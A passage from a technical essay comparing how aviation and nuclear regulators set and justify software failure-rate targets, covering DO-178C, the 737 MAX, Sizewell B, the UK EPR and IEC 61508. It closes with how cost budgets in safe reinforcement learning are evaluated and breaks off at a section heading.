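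The classification sets the failure-rate target. A catastrophic condition may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours on average. The limit is once in 10 million hours for a hazardous condition, which could kill or seriously injure a few people, and once in 100,000 hours for a major condition, which significantly reduces safety margins or increases the crew's workload.

A separate rule forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. The design therefore needs a second line of defence, such as a cut-out that stops the stabiliser's motor. Suppose the motor controller fails once in 100,000 hours, and the stabiliser runs away only if the cut-out has already failed without anyone noticing. To meet the target, the chance that the cut-out is already broken must be no more than one in 10,000:

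10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹

If the cut-out fails once in a million hours, someone has to check it every 100 hours. The FAA prefers that the aircraft check it automatically.

Engineers can make this calculation without testing anything for a billion hours. Records of failed parts can support rates like 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, and engineers can multiply the two rates if the failures are independent. They therefore look for anything that could cause both failures, such as a fire, a power loss or a faulty sensor that feeds several systems. If they cannot show that a group of failures is independent, the FAA counts the whole group as a single failure.

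The FAA may accept a calculated rate of 3 × 10⁻⁹ against its target of 10⁻⁹, because failure records for parts are imprecise. But a calculated rate that meets the target is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. If a failure matters only during landing, the manufacturer cannot average the risk over a long flight and has to apply the limit to each flight as if it lasted one hour.

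### Where 10⁻⁹ came from

The number dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. According to the FAA, British regulators started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They decided that all such faults together should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours on the new aircraft. Analysing every hazard to check the total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

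10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the figures because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. The regulators reached the figure by dividing up an accident rate. Miller's fleet calculation shows why it is reasonable: a failure at this rate would probably never happen in the fleet's lifetime.

The FAA applies the figures only to "statistically controllable" hazards. It treats a mistake in requirements, design or code as an error, which may cause a failure but is not itself a failure. The calculation for the stabiliser therefore covers the controller's electronics but not mistakes in its program. Such a mistake could also stop the cut-out from working if the controller and the cut-out ran the same code.

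### What Level A requires

For simple systems, the FAA accepts direct inspection and exhaustive testing for finding such mistakes. For complex systems, it considers exhaustive testing impossible or impractical, so manufacturers use design assurance, which is more rigorous where a malfunction would have worse effects. The usual standard for software is DO-178C, the 2011 successor to DO-178B, published in Europe as ED-12C. It is not compulsory. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) allows a manufacturer to propose another method if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety.

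DO-178C has five software levels. The developers have to meet a list of objectives for each, and someone other than the author has to check some of them:

| Worst effect of an error | Limit on physical failures, per flight hour | Software level | Objectives (with independent checking) | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 (30) | Every condition, shown to affect the outcome by itself |
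| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 (18) | Every decision, both ways |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 (5) | Every statement |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 26 (2) | No coverage requirement |
| None | No limit | E | 0 | No coverage requirement |

The stabiliser software would normally be Level A. Its developers start with requirements from the system designers, such as "the motor must stop when the pilot pulls the cut-out switch". They break these into more detailed requirements until a programmer can write code directly from them. At each step they record which requirement led to which, so that a reviewer can trace every system requirement to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. The developers must explain any code that has no requirement behind it.

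Independent review guards against people overlooking their own mistakes. At Level A, someone other than the programmer has to confirm that the code meets its detailed requirements, and someone who didn't write those requirements has to check that they are accurate and consistent. This doesn't make the two people's mistakes statistically independent, because people working separately can misunderstand the same problem in the same way, as Knight and Leveson's students did.

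Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Suppose the motor runs if the pilot presses a switch *or* the autopilot commands it, *and* nobody has pulled the cut-out. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but Level A does not require all eight. It requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay the same, and four are enough:

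| Pilot's switch | Autopilot command | Cut-out not pulled | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Runs |
| No | No | Yes | Stops |
| No | Yes | Yes | Runs |
| Yes | No | No | Stops |

The first two rows differ only in the pilot's switch, the second and third only in the autopilot command, and the first and last only in the cut-out. The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with 20 has over a million combinations but can need as few as 21 tests.

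The developers write their tests from the requirements and then measure coverage. If the tests leave some code unexercised, a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code shouldn't be there. But coverage measures only the code that exists. If nobody thought to require that the software compare two sensors before moving the stabiliser, coverage won't reveal that the comparison is missing. The tests also don't follow the operational profile, so passing them all provides no estimate of how often the software will fail in service.

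### Why software gets no failure rate

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the version that the 2024 guidance replaced, said that methods for calculating probabilities did not apply to software because it was not feasible to assess the number or kind of errors left after development and testing. It told manufacturers to follow DO-178A, an earlier edition of the standard, instead.

DO-178C takes the same position. As Daniels and Tudor report, it warns that a software level does not imply a failure rate, and that safety engineers cannot use levels in calculations as they use hardware failure rates. It offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development records, such as how quickly engineers found defects, because available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

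The 10⁻⁹ target still applies to software, but its meaning changes. When Airbus objected to a proposal that seemed to treat assurance levels as safety objectives, EASA replied that, for development errors, the objective "extremely improbable" is translated into a level of confidence in the development process, such as Level A. For the motor controller, "extremely improbable" therefore means a calculated failure rate for the electronics and use of the most demanding development process for the program.

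### Whether the substitute is good enough

Littlewood and Strigini called DO-178B an insufficient method of certification, and they admit that some readers thought this a caricature. But nobody has established how much safety each extra level of rigour provides. Going from Level B to Level A adds two objectives, 12 independent checks and stricter coverage. The limit on physical failures becomes a hundred times lower, but there is no evidence that the extra work on software makes it a hundred times less likely to fail. IEC 61508 also recommends stricter practices at higher levels, and Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that its users still could not agree on what reliability those practices achieve.

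*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, reached a similar conclusion. In manufacturing, inspecting a sample of products gives evidence about the process, and therefore about the uninspected products. The committee thought this reasoning failed for software because developers rarely build the same program twice. A better process can lead to better software, but the correlation is too weak to be evidence that a particular program is dependable. The committee wanted developers to state exactly which properties they claimed and what they assumed about the software's environment, then support each claim with evidence from tests and analysis.

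Daniels and Tudor report that EASA said at a meeting that it would not accept design assurance and quality assurance as the only protection against a common fault that disabled all the flight controls. EASA has promoted separately developed software as one option for further protection. Daniels and Tudor object that this position rests on a draft that EASA never formally issued and on a position paper that regulators have since withdrawn. The FAA disagreed with EASA, and in 2022 the two were still trying to agree on a common approach.

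The main defence of DO-178C is the clean service record that Daniels and Tudor cite, but that record does not separate the effect of the standard from that of backup systems, trained pilots and cautious design. In 1988, the FAA was sceptical of manufacturers using service records to argue that a part could never fail catastrophically, writing that experience without such a failure "may be extensive, but it can never be enough".

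Another defence is that the objectives together form a sound argument, though DO-178C doesn't state it. Michael Holloway, a NASA researcher, set out to do so in *Explicate '78* (2015). In outline, reviews show that the software requirements correctly develop what the system designers asked for, and tests and further reviews show that the code meets those requirements. Tracing and coverage make it unlikely that the code does anything else. The conclusion is that the software does what the system designers asked, with confidence that depends on the software level.

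Writing the argument out makes it easier to challenge one step at a time. It also shows that the conclusion is about correctness and contains no failure rate, so the argument does not answer Littlewood and Strigini. The argument also assumes from the start that the system designers specified the right requirements.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

That assumption failed in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, on 29 October 2018 in Indonesia and 10 March 2019 in Ethiopia, which killed 346 people. The aircraft had a new function called MCAS, which moved the stabiliser nose-down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. In both accidents the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

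According to Daniels and Tudor, the software implemented its requirements correctly, but the requirements led it to apply full nose-down trim after a sensor failure. More tests against those requirements would have confirmed that the software did what Boeing had specified.

Official investigations traced the bad requirements to the hazard assessment. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and correct it. In the simulator tests supporting that assumption, the stabiliser moved but the sensor did not fail. In the accidents, the sensor failure also set off a stall warning and several other alerts, so the crews had much more to deal with than the pilots in the simulator.

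The classification mattered because the ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions. Once Boeing classified the hazard as major, it could let MCAS depend on one sensor, though the aircraft had two. Indonesia's investigators concluded in their final report on the first accident that the assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines and that reliance on a single sensor met all certification requirements. The requirements and the hazard classification were therefore both at fault, and the guidelines Boeing followed were partly responsible.

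Those guidelines had no way to quantify the pilots' response, and the current ones still don't. The FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew error. If a warning is recognisable and the response does not overload the crew, the manufacturer may assume in its analysis that the crew will respond correctly. In its guidance on cockpit design, part of *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, EASA also accepts that crews will make errors and that no validated method can reliably predict how often.

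Even a small chance of pilot failure can cause an aircraft to miss a strict safety target. Suppose a sensor gives false readings once in 100,000 hours and 99% of crews recover. The aircraft would then crash once in 10 million hours, a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic condition. To meet the limit, all but one crew in 10,000 would have to recover. Demonstrating this in a simulator with 95% confidence would require testing about 30,000 unprepared crews without a single failure. The safety analysis can nevertheless assume that pilots always recover, even though their reliability is as hard to test as the software's.

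The National Research Council argued in 2007 that if a system is safe only when people act in a certain way, the evidence should include an estimate of how likely they are to do so. Under the FAA's 2024 guidance, manufacturers should verify that pilots will recognise a warning and can respond in time, and consider what happens if they don't, but they don't have to estimate how likely pilots are to respond correctly. If the crew cannot reliably do what the analysis assumes, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system. The guidance also follows an instruction from Congress, in a 2020 law on aircraft certification, to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times.

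Bad requirements had contributed to earlier accidents. Daniels and Tudor give two examples involving the Airbus A320, and in both the software did what its requirements specified. In Warsaw in 1993, an aircraft overran the runway partly because its spoilers and thrust reversers would not deploy until both main landing gear legs registered weight. In São Paulo in 2007, one reverser was out of order and the pilot pulled back only one thrust lever, but the software required both levers to be in the idle or reverse position before either reverser would work.

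Daniels and Tudor conclude that the industry should concentrate on writing better requirements. This is sensible, but it shows how narrow their defence of DO-178C is. The clean record they cite excludes the MAX accidents because the software met its requirements. That record is therefore much better evidence for how certification checks code against requirements than for how it decides what to require.

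### Why a trained network strains the method

Design assurance works by dividing a system's intended behaviour into written statements small enough to check. Engineers usually train a neural network because they can't divide the task this way. They might write "detect any vehicle on the runway", but not the detailed rules that distinguish a vehicle from a shadow in every kind of weather. Instead, they collect labelled pictures, and a training program adjusts the network's millions of numerical weights until the network's outputs match the labels.

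Tracing then becomes almost useless. Developers can still trace the code that runs the network to requirements, but that code mostly multiplies and adds. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and no individual weight corresponds to a requirement. A reviewer who examined every weight could not tell whether the network would recognise a snowplough. EASA (2026) acknowledges in a conference paper that such behaviour may be difficult to describe fully by breaking down requirements, and that it cannot be separated from the model's data and training.

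Coverage also stops being a useful measure. One picture can run nearly all of the code, because the network performs the same multiplications on every input. The closest thing to a decision is a unit that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A few pictures might switch every unit both ways, but a network with 1,000 of these units has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of settings. The developers could report full coverage after testing hardly any of the network's behaviour.

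Training data serve much of the purpose for a neural network that requirements serve for ordinary software. A wrong label is like a wrong requirement, and having too few examples of foggy runways is like missing one. A network can match such data perfectly and still be dangerous. EASA therefore wants evidence about how developers selected and labelled the data, whether the data represent the conditions in which the system will operate, and how well the model performs on inputs that were not in the training data.

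Much of this evidence is statistical, so demonstrating a very low failure rate again requires a very large number of tests. If a network classifies a million independent test pictures without a mistake, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is three in a million per picture. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour. If a single wrong answer could cause the failure, the test would rule out only rates above about one failure every nine hours. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about 10¹⁴ pictures, each with a label that someone had checked.

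A network's wrong answer on one picture would rarely crash an aircraft, because designers can compare successive pictures or add a simpler runtime monitor. But a network that misses a snowplough in one picture may well miss it in the next, so a system that fails only after several wrong answers in a row may fail much more often than multiplying the per-picture error rates would suggest.

### New rules for machine learning

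EASA published its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025. The proposal, NPA 2025-07, sets out general specifications to match the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act, and covers assurance, human factors and ethics. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the public had three months to comment. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) explained that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the framework to the separate rules for each area of aviation. EASA's September 2026 conference paper lists the first proposal among the agency's recent work but not the second.

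EASA has developed more detailed guidance alongside these rules. It sorts AI systems by how they share work with people:

- Level 0 systems automate the gathering and analysis of information, with no link to decisions.
- Level 1 systems assist a person.
- Level 2 systems make decisions or act automatically under human oversight.
- Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

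These levels describe the human's role and are separate from the software levels in DO-178C. EASA's March 2024 guidance covered Levels 1 and 2. EASA published a proposed third issue on 3 June 2026, and Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists advanced automation among the subjects for the 2024 to 2027 phase of work. A learned policy that flew an aircraft without supervision would be at Level 3.

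Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable where nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. The ECA also rejects the idea that calling a system AI justifies less control or understanding. Applied strictly, the ECA's position could rule out most large neural networks in critical roles. EASA is less restrictive and asks for a level of explanation suited to the safety and operational context.

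The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, calls for introducing AI gradually, beginning with lower-risk uses, and for working within existing certification methods where possible. It distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from systems that continue to learn in operation. Engineers can test the first kind as a fixed design, but the second changes after approval, so evidence about the approved version may no longer apply. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods and does not set requirements that a manufacturer could certify a network against.

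Engineers also need a detailed standard that would do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. SAE and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, set up a joint working group to write one, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. The group planned to start with models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service. That scope would suit a runway-recognition network better than a policy that learned to fly by trial and error. EASA classes reinforcement learning, the usual method for training such policies, as an emerging technology, and scheduled it for discussion at its AI conference in September 2026.

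## Nuclear protection systems

British nuclear regulators, unlike aviation regulators, ask for a failure rate for software, and testing can often confirm the figure required for a reactor's protection system. A protection system monitors measurements such as temperature and pressure. If they move outside safe limits, it shuts the reactor down and starts emergency cooling. These demands on the system may be a year apart.

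### Why demands are easier to test than hours

Ladkin and Littlewood explain that each demand can count as a separate trial even if the program has a memory. For example, software that shuts down a reactor when the temperature rises too fast has to store several readings to work out the rate. Its demands can still count as separate trials if it decides within a short time and resets before the next demand. Flight-control software has no such break in which to reset.

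Demonstrating a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 simulated demands without a failure. If each one takes ten minutes, a single test rig can run them in about 320 days. If a real demand occurs once a year, the test covers 46,000 years of demands, and 10⁻⁴ per demand amounts to about 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. To demonstrate the same hourly rate, a control system would need about 400 million hours of testing without a failure.

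The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, highly recommends tests of this kind. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, restricts them to systems that act on demand. The simulated demands need realistic frequencies, which are hard to estimate for a reactor because most serious accidents have never happened at the plant. Engineers have to derive the frequencies from models. A small leak and a large pipe break may exercise different parts of the code, so an error in their proportions affects the result.

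### Sizewell B

The Sizewell B nuclear power station, on the Suffolk coast, began operating in 1995 with two protection systems. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. The secondary system is far simpler and uses hardwired magnetic logic instead of software. A minister told Parliament in a written answer that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary against the "less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989).

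Dividing the work this way gives the most protection against the most frequent faults. If a fault occurs once a year and both systems together fail on one demand in 10 million, the reactor would face that fault without protection once in 10 million years. For a fault that occurs only once in 1,000 years, the primary system alone can achieve the same result with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴.

Regulators' documents confirm Littlewood and Strigini's figure of 10⁻⁷ for the two systems together, but differ on the primary system. ONR divides the total into 10⁻³ for the primary and 10⁻⁴ for the secondary. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which was then responsible for nuclear safety, gave 10⁻⁴ for the primary system alone in a 2009 letter, *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture*, which ONR now publishes. The letter applies the 10⁻⁷ only to the most frequent faults.

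Littlewood offers a likely explanation. The original requirement for the primary system was 10⁻⁴, but the experts who reviewed the evidence agreed that it supported only 10⁻³. Engineers then re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and concluded that 10⁻³ was enough. For any fault that only the primary system covers, this means accepting ten times the original risk. Relaxing a target after seeing the evidence is reasonable if the original target was stricter than the plant needed, though it looks suspicious.

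The experts had evidence about the software from the supplier's production process, an independent analysis of the code, and a large programme of tests. The system has four channels, any two of which can trigger it. The software mattered so much because all four channels run the same code.

The code analysis used MALPAS, a set of tools for examining a program without running it. Littlewood describes it as the largest exercise of its kind yet attempted, but some of the more complex parts of the code could not be analysed. Ward (1993), in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System*, cites related work by two engineers at Nuclear Electric, the station's operator, on showing that the contents of the memory chips were equivalent to the source code. That check matters because a compiler can introduce a fault that analysing the source code would not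 find.

*Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes tests planned for the second half of 1992, in which engineers would run a representative set of the equipment with a test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates. According to Littlewood, the tests done for licensing were intensive, but their inputs didn't have the same frequencies as real demands, so nobody could calculate a failure probability from them.

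Engineers ran a statistical test of 46,000 demands only after the regulator had licensed the system, so the licensing decision rested on judgement rather than on this test. A test without failures would have supported the original failure probability of 10⁻⁴ with 99% confidence, but Littlewood doesn't report the outcome. The plant's service record could not have replaced the test, because with one real demand a year since 1995, even a perfect record would only support a failure probability below about 10%.

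Testing the combined figure of 10⁻⁷ directly would take 46 million demands, or nearly 900 years on one rig at ten minutes per demand. ONR says the case for this figure relied on the secondary system being simple hardware. The figure also leaves almost no room for both systems failing from a common cause. The allowance of 10⁻⁵ in the earlier two-channel example is 100 times the whole requirement, so the 10⁻⁷ claim needs unusually strong evidence that the two systems have little in common.

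### Two kinds of evidence and a ceiling

By default, ONR expects a plant's operator to claim no better than about three failures in ten demands for a computer-based system. To justify a lower failure rate, the operator has to provide two kinds of evidence.

ONR calls the first kind "production excellence". The developers should follow current standards, use a modern quality management system and test every function. People who did not specify or design the system should check the finished product against its specification. The system should undergo further tests after installation at the plant.

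The other kind is independent confidence-building, in which a team independent of the supplier examines the finished software, preferably by methods the supplier didn't use, and reviews the supplier's tests. An operator would normally include static analysis of the code and the 46,000 simulated demands in this work. The team should work on the final product, because a later change could introduce a fault they had no chance to find.

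If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, ONR expects the operator to fix them, re-examine the production process, look for similar mistakes elsewhere and repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence. This is sensible, because a supposedly finished program with many obvious mistakes probably has less obvious ones too.

An operator can make up for a weakness in production with extra work, but the independent team cannot count that work as its own. For example, if the supplier ran a static analysis to compensate for poor records, the team might use a different tool. ONR expects less of one kind of evidence when the other is strong, provided both are sound. Several nuclear regulators also state, in a joint position that ONR publishes, that checking and testing the final code cannot be the whole safety assessment.

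The combined confidence that testing and code analysis provide is much harder to judge. Littlewood asks how much more confident an assessor should become on learning, after a long, successful test, that code analysis also found no problems. The gain could be very small if both relied on the same mistaken specification. Experts settle such questions informally, and Littlewood thinks formal methods for combining evidence make their reasoning more consistent but do not guarantee that it is right.

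ONR considers 10⁻⁴ the best figure anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based safety system, however good the evidence. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), one of ONR's sources, is the report of an official study group that Littlewood chaired. The group concluded that only quite modest software reliability can be demonstrated, and that safety cases should not require more.

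The ceiling comes from doubts about the test and the rest of the assessment, not from the statistics. Ten test rigs could run the 460,000 demands needed for 10⁻⁵ in about 320 days, but those doubts would remain. A one in 10,000 chance that the test and assessment had missed a system that always fails would by itself put the failure probability at 10⁻⁴. ONR accepts that better techniques might one day support a lower figure, so the ceiling is compatible with Littlewood and Strigini's view that no fixed limit applies to every system.

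The same test can also support two different figures, depending on the confidence level. ONR normally wants 95% to 99% confidence, but analysts who calculate the risk of a whole plant usually use best estimates, which means 50% confidence. Supporting a figure of 10⁻⁴ takes about 46,000 clean demands at 99% confidence but only about 7,000 at 50%. A test with 46,000 clean demands therefore supports 10⁻⁴ as a safety claim and about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ as a best estimate. Using the best estimate to justify the system itself would overstate the evidence nearly sevenfold.

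### The UK EPR

In 2009, the French companies EDF and Areva challenged this ceiling with the UK EPR, the design that EDF is now building at Hinkley Point C. They claimed a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ for the main protection system and 10⁻⁴ for a second computer-based system that served as its backup. Multiplied together, these claims give 10⁻⁹, which is a hundred times stricter than the figure for Sizewell B. The regulator had not asked for 10⁻⁹, although Littlewood and Strigini describe it as a requirement.

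HSE wrote that the two claims would be very difficult, if not impossible, to substantiate. The first was beyond the 10⁻⁴ ceiling. The second was at the ceiling, but HSE knew of no evidence that the developers had followed the nuclear standards for protection systems. The same company had originally developed both systems, which exchanged a great deal of data.

HSE also objected that less critical systems could send signals to the protection system, including some that affected whether it was allowed to act. In British practice, data usually flows only from the protection system to less critical systems. One of the reactor's normal control systems also used the same computer platform as the protection system, so a fault in that platform could upset the reactor and disable the protection at the same time. Multiplying the frequency of upsets by the probability of failure on demand would understate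 the risk in that case, because the upset and the failure would have the same cause.

The companies had tested how sensitive their risk estimates were to the reliability figures claimed for the computers, although nobody had demonstrated that the software was that reliable. HSE concluded that lower, more credible figures would probably bring the plant's estimated risk close to or above the Basic Safety Levels, HSE's limits for tolerable risk.

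HSE suggested a backup without computers, which the EPR at Olkiluoto in Finland already had. The companies proposed one, along with lower claims, and HSE found this encouraging enough to let the assessment continue. ONR's *Issues Arising from RI02* gives the revised figures:

| System | Original claim | Revised claim |
|---|---|---|
| Main protection system | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Computer-based backup | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |
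| Backup without computers | None | 10⁻³ |

ONR accepted that these changes, together with one-way communication from the protection system and better displays and manual controls, had addressed the main concerns about the design. The three revised figures still multiply to 10⁻⁹, but the two computer-based systems now contribute only 10⁻⁶, and the remaining 10⁻³ comes from equipment that cannot share their software faults. ONR still required the companies to justify the figures both separately and in combination. The combined figure applies only to faults that all three systems can handle, and only if the systems fail independently.

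### Diversity in the United States

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies less on a failure probability for the software. Under a policy it adopted in 1993, the designer of a digital protection system assumes that a software fault disables every copy of a program just as an accident begins. The designer then checks that the plant can still cope with each accident in its safety analysis. If the fault would disable a necessary safety function, the plant must have a different means of performing that function or achieving the same protection.

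In Britain, passing 46,000 simulated demands could help to justify a claim that a program's probability of failure per demand is 10⁻⁴. The American analysis assumes that the same program fails, and the designer has to show what happens next. The NRC still requires careful development, but this step treats good and mediocre programs the same.

This avoids estimating how often the software fails, but it works only if the backup is different enough. The NRC's method for judging this, NUREG/CR-6303, is to check whether the systems differ in aspects such as their design, equipment, input signals and the people who built them. More kinds of difference make a shared fault less likely, but the method doesn't calculate by how much. Separately written programs can still fail on the same inputs, and ONR regards it as an open question how to show that two complex computer systems fail independently.

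The two countries' approaches are closer in practice than they sound. ONR refers its inspectors to NUREG/CR-6303 for detailed guidance. When a function needs to be more reliable than 10⁻⁴, ONR expects a simple hardware backup, though it allows a special case for two different computer-based systems. Since 2023, the NRC has accepted arguments based on how much risk a shared software failure would add, and these again require an estimate of how likely that failure is.

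### Integrity levels in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 links failure-rate targets to working practices through four safety integrity levels, or SILs. As Daniels and Tudor report, the bands are:

| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

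Suppose engineers decide that a shut-off valve on a chemical reactor must fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. They assign the shut-off function to SIL 3, and any software it depends on gets the same level. For the hardware, they can calculate a failure rate from records of similar parts. For the software, they follow the design and checking techniques that the standard recommends for SIL 3.

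Ladkin and Littlewood find it odd that the standard doesn't require anyone to show that the software reaches the inherited reliability. If the software alone fails once in 100 demands, the valve cannot meet its target, whatever techniques the programmers used. Ladkin and Littlewood think developers should routinely demonstrate the software's share, but know of very few cases in which they have done so adequately. The standard highly recommends statistical testing for validating a SIL 4 system, according to Daniels and Tudor, but does not require it.

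Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody agrees what the practices achieve. This is especially serious for protection systems, because researchers could test how often the practices deliver the promised reliability. Showing with 95% confidence that a SIL 3 system meets the highest failure probability its level allows takes 3,000 failure-free demands, and a SIL 4 system takes 30,000. Repeating this for a few dozen systems would be expensive but feasible. For continuous control systems at SIL 4, each check would take 300 million failure-free hours, so the lack of evidence is easier to excuse.

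ONR uses the levels cautiously. It sorts nuclear systems into three classes by their importance to safety, then sets the practices it expects and the claims it will consider:

| Class | Practices expected | Usual claim, per demand | Best claim with stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most important) | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
| 3 | SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |

In each class, the usual claim is the least demanding figure in the band for those practices. A Class 2 system built to SIL 2 therefore starts with a claim of 10⁻², and the operator needs a stronger case to claim 10⁻³. This margin is a sensible response to doubt about the practices, though ONR has no better data than anyone else on whether a factor of ten is the right size. The 1998 study group had already concluded that following the standards of the time was not enough to confirm that a system was fit for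 purpose.

### Predicted core damage and the accident record

These figures for protection systems are used to predict the core-damage frequency, which is how often an accident would seriously damage a reactor's fuel. EDF Energy describes the calculation for the UK EPR. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a pipe break or a loss of power. They use fault trees to estimate how likely each safety system is to fail, and event trees to follow the combinations of failures that lead to core damage. They then add up the results to get a frequency per reactor per year.

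Software is a weak point in this calculation because analysts have good failure data for pumps and valves but not for programs. A workshop report published by ONR found that they lacked guidance on producing best estimates for software. Without that guidance, they can end up using figures so cautious that software appears to dominate the risk.

International guidelines set a goal of no more than 10⁻⁴ core-damage accidents per reactor-year for existing plants and 10⁻⁵ for new ones. Designers of the newest reactors often predict less than 10⁻⁶. The world's nuclear power stations have had three major core-damage accidents (Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011) in about 20,000 reactor-years, a rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year.

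With three events, the 95% interval for the accident rate runs from one in 32,000 reactor-years to one in 2,300. The record is compatible with the goal for existing plants, since a true rate of 10⁻⁴ would produce three or more accidents about a third of the time. It is hard to reconcile with an average of 10⁻⁵, which would produce that many in only about one in 900 records of this length.

This estimate depends on what is counted. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting damaged reactors instead of accidents gives five and raises the estimate to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. But a single tsunami disabled all three reactors, so the meltdowns were not independent. Both counts leave out partial fuel melts at several early and experimental reactors.

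An average over seven decades is weak evidence about a new design. Chernobyl's reactor was a very different type from Sizewell B, and operators everywhere changed their plants after each accident. The few EPRs in operation, in China, Finland and France, have roughly 20 reactor-years between them. If none has had a core-damage accident, the 95% upper bound on their accident rate is about one every seven years per reactor. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year from operation alone would take 300,000 reactor-years without an accident, or 750 years with 400 identical reactors.

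The accident record is even weaker evidence about whether protection systems work when needed. At Three Mile Island and Fukushima, the reactors shut down as intended, and the fuel melted because cooling failed afterwards. The many successful shutdowns over those 20,000 reactor-years are better evidence, but they come from many different systems, most of them without software.

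## What evaluation episodes show about a cost budget

A cost budget plays the same role for a learned policy as a failure-rate target does for a reactor's protection system. Developers choose the budget, train a policy to stay within it, then run evaluation episodes to check whether it does. Two 2026 studies of safe reinforcement learning ran 100 and 128 episodes for each policy, whereas Sizewell B's protection software went through 46,000 simulated demands.

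### The constrained problem

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. To include safety, developers score harm separately, as a cost. If the policy receives reward *r*ₜ and cost *c*ₜ at step *t* of an episode, the problem is to

maximise E[sum of *r*ₜ] subject to E[sum of *c*ₜ] ≤ *d*

where E means the average over all the episodes the policy might produce, and *d* is the cost budget. Mathematicians call this a constrained Markov decision process. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), proposed making it the standard formulation. The main alternative is to subtract a penalty for harm from the reward, but then the designer has to guess the right penalty. If it is too small, the policy learns to behave dangerously, and if it is too large, the policy may learn nothing.

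The budget limits only the average cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that has no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, within a budget of 25, yet one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) likewise objects that averaging treats rare, severe events as equal to frequent, mild ones.

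For a catastrophe, the simplest cost is 1 if a violation occurs and 0 otherwise, with the episode ending at the violation. *Recovery RL* (2020) points out that the expected cost then equals the probability of a violation. A budget of 10⁻⁶ is therefore an ordinary failure-rate target of at most one episode in a million with a violation.

This holds only if late costs count as much as early ones. Many algorithms discount future costs, multiplying the cost at step *t* by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) notes that many tasks nevertheless set the budget as an undiscounted total, and that the budget and the cost must use the same scale. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts for only 0.0066, so a policy could violate at that step in every episode and still meet a discounted budget of 0.01.

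### Budgets and episodes in current benchmarks

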